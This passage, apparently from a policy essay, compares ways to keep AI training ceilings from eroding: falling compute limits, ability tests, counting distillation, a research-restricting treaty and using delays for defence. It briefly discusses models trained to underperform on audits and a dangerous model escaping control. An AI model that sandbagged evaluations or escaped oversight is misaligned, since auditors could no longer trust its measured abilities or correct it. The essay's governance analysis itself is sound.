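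The draft wording would still work only for methods the regulator knows about. Companies would have the same motive Popp described for pollution control, to keep quiet about improvements that would tighten their own limit. A fixed schedule therefore deals with baseline erosion, but with induced erosion only if regulators find out about the extra progress and revise the schedule.

### Limiting measured ability

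A limit on what a model can do applies even when algorithms improve. A developer who finds a cheaper way to reach the forbidden level is still not allowed to reach it, so the main reason to make training cheaper disappears. In principle, this addresses both baseline and induced erosion.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) asks Congress to pass a law combining risk assessments, testing, evaluators inside the companies, a limit on how fast AI can improve AI, and control of the overall pace of AI development. According to Michael Parekh's newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero* (2026), government or licensed testers could block both a model's release and its training. Past certain levels of ability, developers could not train or deploy a model unless its safety and security had improved to match.

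Lifland and colleagues would use measured ability less directly. Regulators would track it with an index that includes some private tests, and would change how much compute companies may use for research if ability rose too fast. An error in the tests would then make the allowance too high or too low, and regulators could correct it the next time they measured.

However, tests may come too late. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit ability, but chose compute because nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. By the end of training, the forbidden model may already exist and someone may have copied it. Testers can reduce this risk by testing versions saved during training and stopping the run early, though this gives up some permitted ability. On Epoch AI's index, where the best score rises by about 14 points a year, stopping three points short of the limit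 gives up about two and a half months of progress.

Unreliable tests are a harder problem. *The Closing Window*, by Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), warns that benchmarks often miss important abilities and that scores are hard to translate into levels of risk. A company could also train its model to do badly on the test. Lifland and colleagues think auditors could usually catch this by training the model further on the tested task to see whether a hidden skill emerged, and by having AI systems search the company's research for signs of deliberate underperformance. Auditors would also need to test at the highest reasoning effort.

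These methods work for a handful of companies that let auditors in, but not for developers nobody has noticed, and cheaper training increases the number of such developers. An ability limit therefore also needs some monitoring of chips, if only to find the models that require testing.

### Counting distillation, fine-tuning and inference

A regulator that keeps a compute limit can count more kinds of compute toward it. Pistillo and Villalobos propose this for the thresholds in American and European law, and a ceiling could use the same rules. The last column of the table shows their figures applied to a model whose developer reports 2 × 10^25 FLOP.

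| Method | What the regulator would count | Adjusted total (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, or further training of a finished model | The extra compute, if it exceeds 15% of the original training | 2.4 × 10^25, if fine-tuning adds 20% |
| Distillation and other reuse of an existing model | A saving of up to tenfold | Up to 2 × 10^26 |
| Model expansion, or enlarging a trained model and training it again | A saving of 20% to 76% | 2.5 × 10^25 to 8.3 × 10^25 |
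| Inference at 100 to 1,000 times the compute-optimal amount | A saving of about a hundredfold | About 2 × 10^27 |

Under a ceiling of 10^26 FLOP, the developer could fine-tune or expand this model, but not distil it from a stronger one at the full tenfold saving or sell it with very heavy inference.

The 15% threshold is based on evidence that fine-tuning improves performance by a statistically significant amount, about 2%, once it uses 14.4% of the original training compute. The threshold now looks too generous, because reinforcement learning made OpenAI's o3 far more capable than GPT-4o with no change in pretraining loss. A developer who kept this stage just under 15% would not have to count it toward the ceiling. Counting every operation after pretraining would be simpler and harder to exploit.

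Senate Bill 1047 would have treated a covered model as a new one if someone fine-tuned it with at least 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost of more than $10 million. It would have classed models with lighter modifications separately, as derivatives.

New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature first passed it in June 2025, covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million, and any model distilled from one of these using more than $5 million of compute. Governor Hochul signed the act that December, after agreeing with legislators to bring it closer to California's SB 53. The Californian law adds the compute from later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to a model's total but has no clause on distillation. If New York's final text follows that definition, a distilled model is covered only when its own training uses more than 10^26 operations.

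Even the first version would have missed most distillation. Training a 32-billion-parameter student model on DeepSeek-R1's answers took about 8 × 10^20 FLOP, which would cost a few thousand dollars at the price the European Commission assumed for large runs. A cost threshold low enough to catch that model would also catch thousands of harmless projects.

Critics can fairly call the multipliers crude. A tenfold multiplier for distillation is too high for a company that used a few thousand answers from another model and too low for one that copied a single narrow skill. The multiplier for heavy inference is even cruder, because the user often decides how long a model reasons, months after the developer reported its training compute. A regulator could assess each model at the highest reasoning setting its developer sells. That would work for a company that runs its own service but not for an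 open-weight model, which users can let reason for as long as they like.

Regulators also cannot independently check the figures. Ansari points out that the European Union, the United States and Britain all rely on companies' own reports and cannot tell whether a company has avoided a threshold by distilling, fine-tuning or splitting its training across several reporting entities. Auditors inside the company could search the training data for another model's text, but they would have to know what to look for.

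A broader count mainly addresses induced erosion, because it includes the methods that a cap on training would push developers toward. Developers can still clean their data and improve their algorithms, so baseline erosion continues. Caputo argued in early 2025 that laws based on the scale of pretraining would become less effective as companies moved to reasoning. Pretraining then sped up again in 2026, which suggests that a law should not depend on either stage alone.

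### Restricting the research

Scher and other colleagues of Barnett's at MIRI drafted a treaty to address the source of both kinds of erosion. It would postpone artificial superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every mental task, until developers could build it safely. Scher's team says this might take decades. The United States and China would lead the coalition, and each could veto decisions by the coalition's technical body.

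| Activity | Limit | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| New training run | Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
| New training run | 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Allowed if inspectors approve it and it uses only listed methods |
| Further training of a model older than the treaty | Above 10^23 FLOP | Banned |
| Owning a cluster of chips | More than 16 H100s or their equivalent | Allowed only in declared facilities that inspectors monitor |

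The top limit is a quarter of what DeepSeek used to train R1. People could go on using the models that already exist.

Without a ban on research, these numbers would not hold for long. Sixteen unmonitored chips can do 10^22 operations in a week. If efficiency triples every year, an ability that takes 10^24 FLOP to train today will take 10^22 in 4.2 years, and anyone with such a cluster could then train it undetected. If a ban on research held the yearly gain to 1.3-fold, this would take more than 17 years. Scher and colleagues also worry about sudden jumps, which might come with little warning. They cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the compute needed for training 7.2-fold, equal to about two years of ordinary progress.

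The treaty would therefore prohibit or control work on better training methods for general-purpose AI, on training spread across many small sites, and on more efficient AI chips. Member states could not fund, publish or teach prohibited research. Applied work in fields such as medicine, materials and robotics would stay legal.

#### How inspectors would check

Each country would have 120 days to find its larger clusters and move them into declared facilities. No run above 10^22 FLOP could start until American and Chinese inspectors were present and had approved it in writing. The inspectors could rerun a declared job to check that it was what the operator said, or connect chips with slow cables, which allow a finished model to answer questions but make large-scale training impractical. The owner would have to switch off any chips whose use the inspectors could not verify.

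To check for banned research, inspectors would interview scientists who used to work on restricted topics, track their employment and place auditors in organisations that might resume the work. Informants could claim asylum. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom a few hundred are critical. Inspectors would also check the training code of runs between the two compute limits, where an unfamiliar method would be evidence of banned research.

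#### Scientific freedom

Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is normally a bad idea and say they are not excited about it. They argue it is necessary because AI improves through both compute and algorithms, so if only one is limited, progress in the other can make up the difference.

The precedents for restricting research are weaker than they look. The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made information about nuclear weapons secret by default, even when a private citizen discovered it, but the government dropped the 1979 case that might have led the Supreme Court to decide whether this is constitutional. In 1975, biologists meeting at Asilomar in California agreed not to carry out some dangerous experiments with recombinant DNA, but the agreement was voluntary, and far less money depended on their field than now depends on AI.

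An authoritarian government could also use the monitoring. The treaty's drafters accept this but think the present course is more dangerous, since it could leave one to ten people in control of the most powerful technology ever built. That reply will persuade only readers who already expect superintelligence fairly soon.

#### Feasibility

The ban would be hard to enforce. Researchers could have developed about half of the 36 techniques in Barnett's catalogue with eight H100s, and the treaty leaves clusters of 16 unmonitored. Much of the research could therefore continue despite limits on chips, so the treaty would have to rely on law, interviews and informants. Those should work fairly well against a company that needs hundreds of staff, but poorly against three people in a rented office.

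AI that can do research makes the problem worse. *The Closing Window* notes that restrictions on human scientists would be far less effective once AI could automate their work. When Scher and colleagues drafted their treaty, it was not obvious that existing models could advance AI much just by being run, so the treaty lets people keep using them. METR's estimate that AI assistance accounts for most of Anthropic's recent acceleration makes that assumption doubtful. A treaty signed now would probably have to monitor how people use models as well as how they train them, which Scher and colleagues say would be more invasive.

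Countries might also stay outside the agreement. The drafters estimate that a Chinese company would catch up about six months after an American halt, and that if both countries halted, the next country would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. The MIRI Technical Governance Team replies that a coalition controlling advanced chips, chip factories and cloud computing could detect and deter outsiders even if some countries didn't sign. That is plausible while TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes about 90% of the most advanced chips, but it becomes less plausible as efficiency improves, because outsiders then need fewer of those chips.

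The tools for a less intrusive treaty do not exist yet. Ansari cites an estimate that meters built into chips would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely. Until then, each power would have to let the other's inspectors into its data centres. Scher and colleagues say neither government has the political will for this today, and propose starting with milder steps that build trust.

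### Losses that governments could not reverse

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett argues that a government that waits until the danger is clearer would permanently lose some of its ability to restrain AI. He lists 15 ways governments could lose this ability and rates how hard each would be to undo.

| Rating | Examples |
|---|---|
| Reversible (4) | Countries refuse inspections; AI companies gain political influence |
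| Difficult (6) | Untracked chips spread; society comes to depend on AI |
| Almost impossible (5) | Algorithms keep improving; a new way of building AI needs far less compute; a catastrophically dangerous model exists, escapes or starts to run on its own |

The last row consists entirely of software and knowledge. Police can find a smuggled chip, but a training method can't be taken back once engineers around the world know it. A company also can't prove that it has deleted a model, because ordinary training leaves copies on many chips and in many saved versions.

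The erosion that a ceiling induces is more serious than its size suggests, because if a badly designed ceiling leads somebody to publish a better method, that method remains available after the ceiling is repealed. A government that imposes a ceiling too early loses some years of better AI but can recover most of that loss by lifting the limit, whereas a ceiling imposed too late may be of no use.

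The weakness in Barnett's argument is that it could make almost any restriction urgent, since he accepts that nobody knows where the points of no return lie. But the steps he recommends for now are modest. Governments would track chips, keep chipmaking in a few places and pay for research on monitoring. These steps don't require limiting any model, and they would also be useful under every other design described here.

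### Using the delay

The last approach uses a ceiling to gain time. It builds on the head start that Pilz, Heim and Brown describe, the period before a dangerous ability becomes cheap. Helen Toner, who studies AI policy at Georgetown University, calls this period an "adaptation buffer" in her 2025 essay *Nonproliferation Is the Wrong Approach to AI Misuse*. She thinks using it well is more realistic and less authoritarian than trying to stop the ability from spreading. The falling compute limit supports her view, since by its tenth year a government would be inspecting gaming cards.

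How much delay a country needs depends on the defence. In June 2026 Anthropic needed less than three weeks to train a filter against the technique that had worried Washington. Repairing software at hospitals and power companies takes far longer, because each one has to install the repair. Putting meters in chips might take up to eight years.

| Source of delay | Approximate length |
|---|---|
| Suspension of Fable 5 | 19 days |
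| Anthropic's postponement of its next pretraining run | At least 6 weeks |
| Usual lag of open-weight models in cybersecurity | 6–7 months |
| The United States slows down alone | 6 months to a year |
| International agreement | Years, possibly decades |

The range for an American slowdown combines the MIRI estimate with a more hopeful one from Lifland and colleagues. They put the American lead at four to eight months, but expect China would need about a year to catch up if it had no new American models to copy. They estimate that a year, used wisely, would reduce the risk substantially.

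Induced erosion shortens the buffer. If it cuts the life of a tenfold gap from 25 months to 20, as in the earlier example, a defence that takes two years will no longer be ready in time, though one that takes 18 months still will. Governments that plan this way should aim to finish their defences well before the estimated date.

#### Who uses the time

A delay does little good if only the laboratories use it. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for "wise use of the time we gain", and at the end of November Amodei's company, Anthropic, offered an example. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company stopped the general release of new advanced models so that safety work could catch up. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) adds that more than 100 staff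 are moving to safety. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build a stronger one, and Amodei wants a law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

These measures strengthen Anthropic's own defences. A power company benefits from the pause only if somebody tells it what the unreleased model can do, or uses the model to find faults in its software. Anthropic gave Mythos to selected defenders in April, but the government's directive in June cut off their access to Mythos 5 for two weeks, so the delay helped attackers and defenders about equally during that time.

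A limit on training is safer against theft than a limit on release because nobody has built the dangerous model, but it leaves defenders to guess what is coming. Under a limit on release, the company has the model and can show defenders what to expect.

Scher and colleagues raise the strongest objection, that some attacks, such as those using biological weapons, may be cheap and nearly impossible to defend against. Even where defence eventually succeeds, attackers may have the tools for a while before defences are ready. Pilz and colleagues concede this for some technologies.

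The objection applies more to biology than to computer security. A software repair is as easy to copy as an attack, and the best models can help write it, so a delay of a few months could make a real difference. A similar delay would not give every hospital a treatment for an unknown pathogen. A government could reasonably use limits to gain time against cyberattacks and set stricter limits against biological threats.

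### Which erosion each design answers

| Design | Baseline erosion | Induced erosion | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute limit that falls on a schedule | Yes, until the limit reaches machines that nobody can monitor | Only if regulators detect the extra progress and cut faster | Baseline |
| Limit on measured ability | Yes, for developers whom testers can find | Yes, for the same developers | Both |
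| Counting distillation, fine-tuning and inference | No, because algorithms and data keep improving | Partly, by charging for the usual ways around a cap | Induced |
| Restricting efficiency research | Yes, as far as the ban holds | Yes, as far as the ban holds | Both |
| Using the delay to prepare | Does not slow it | Does not slow it, and loses time to it | Neither, though good defences make both less harmful |
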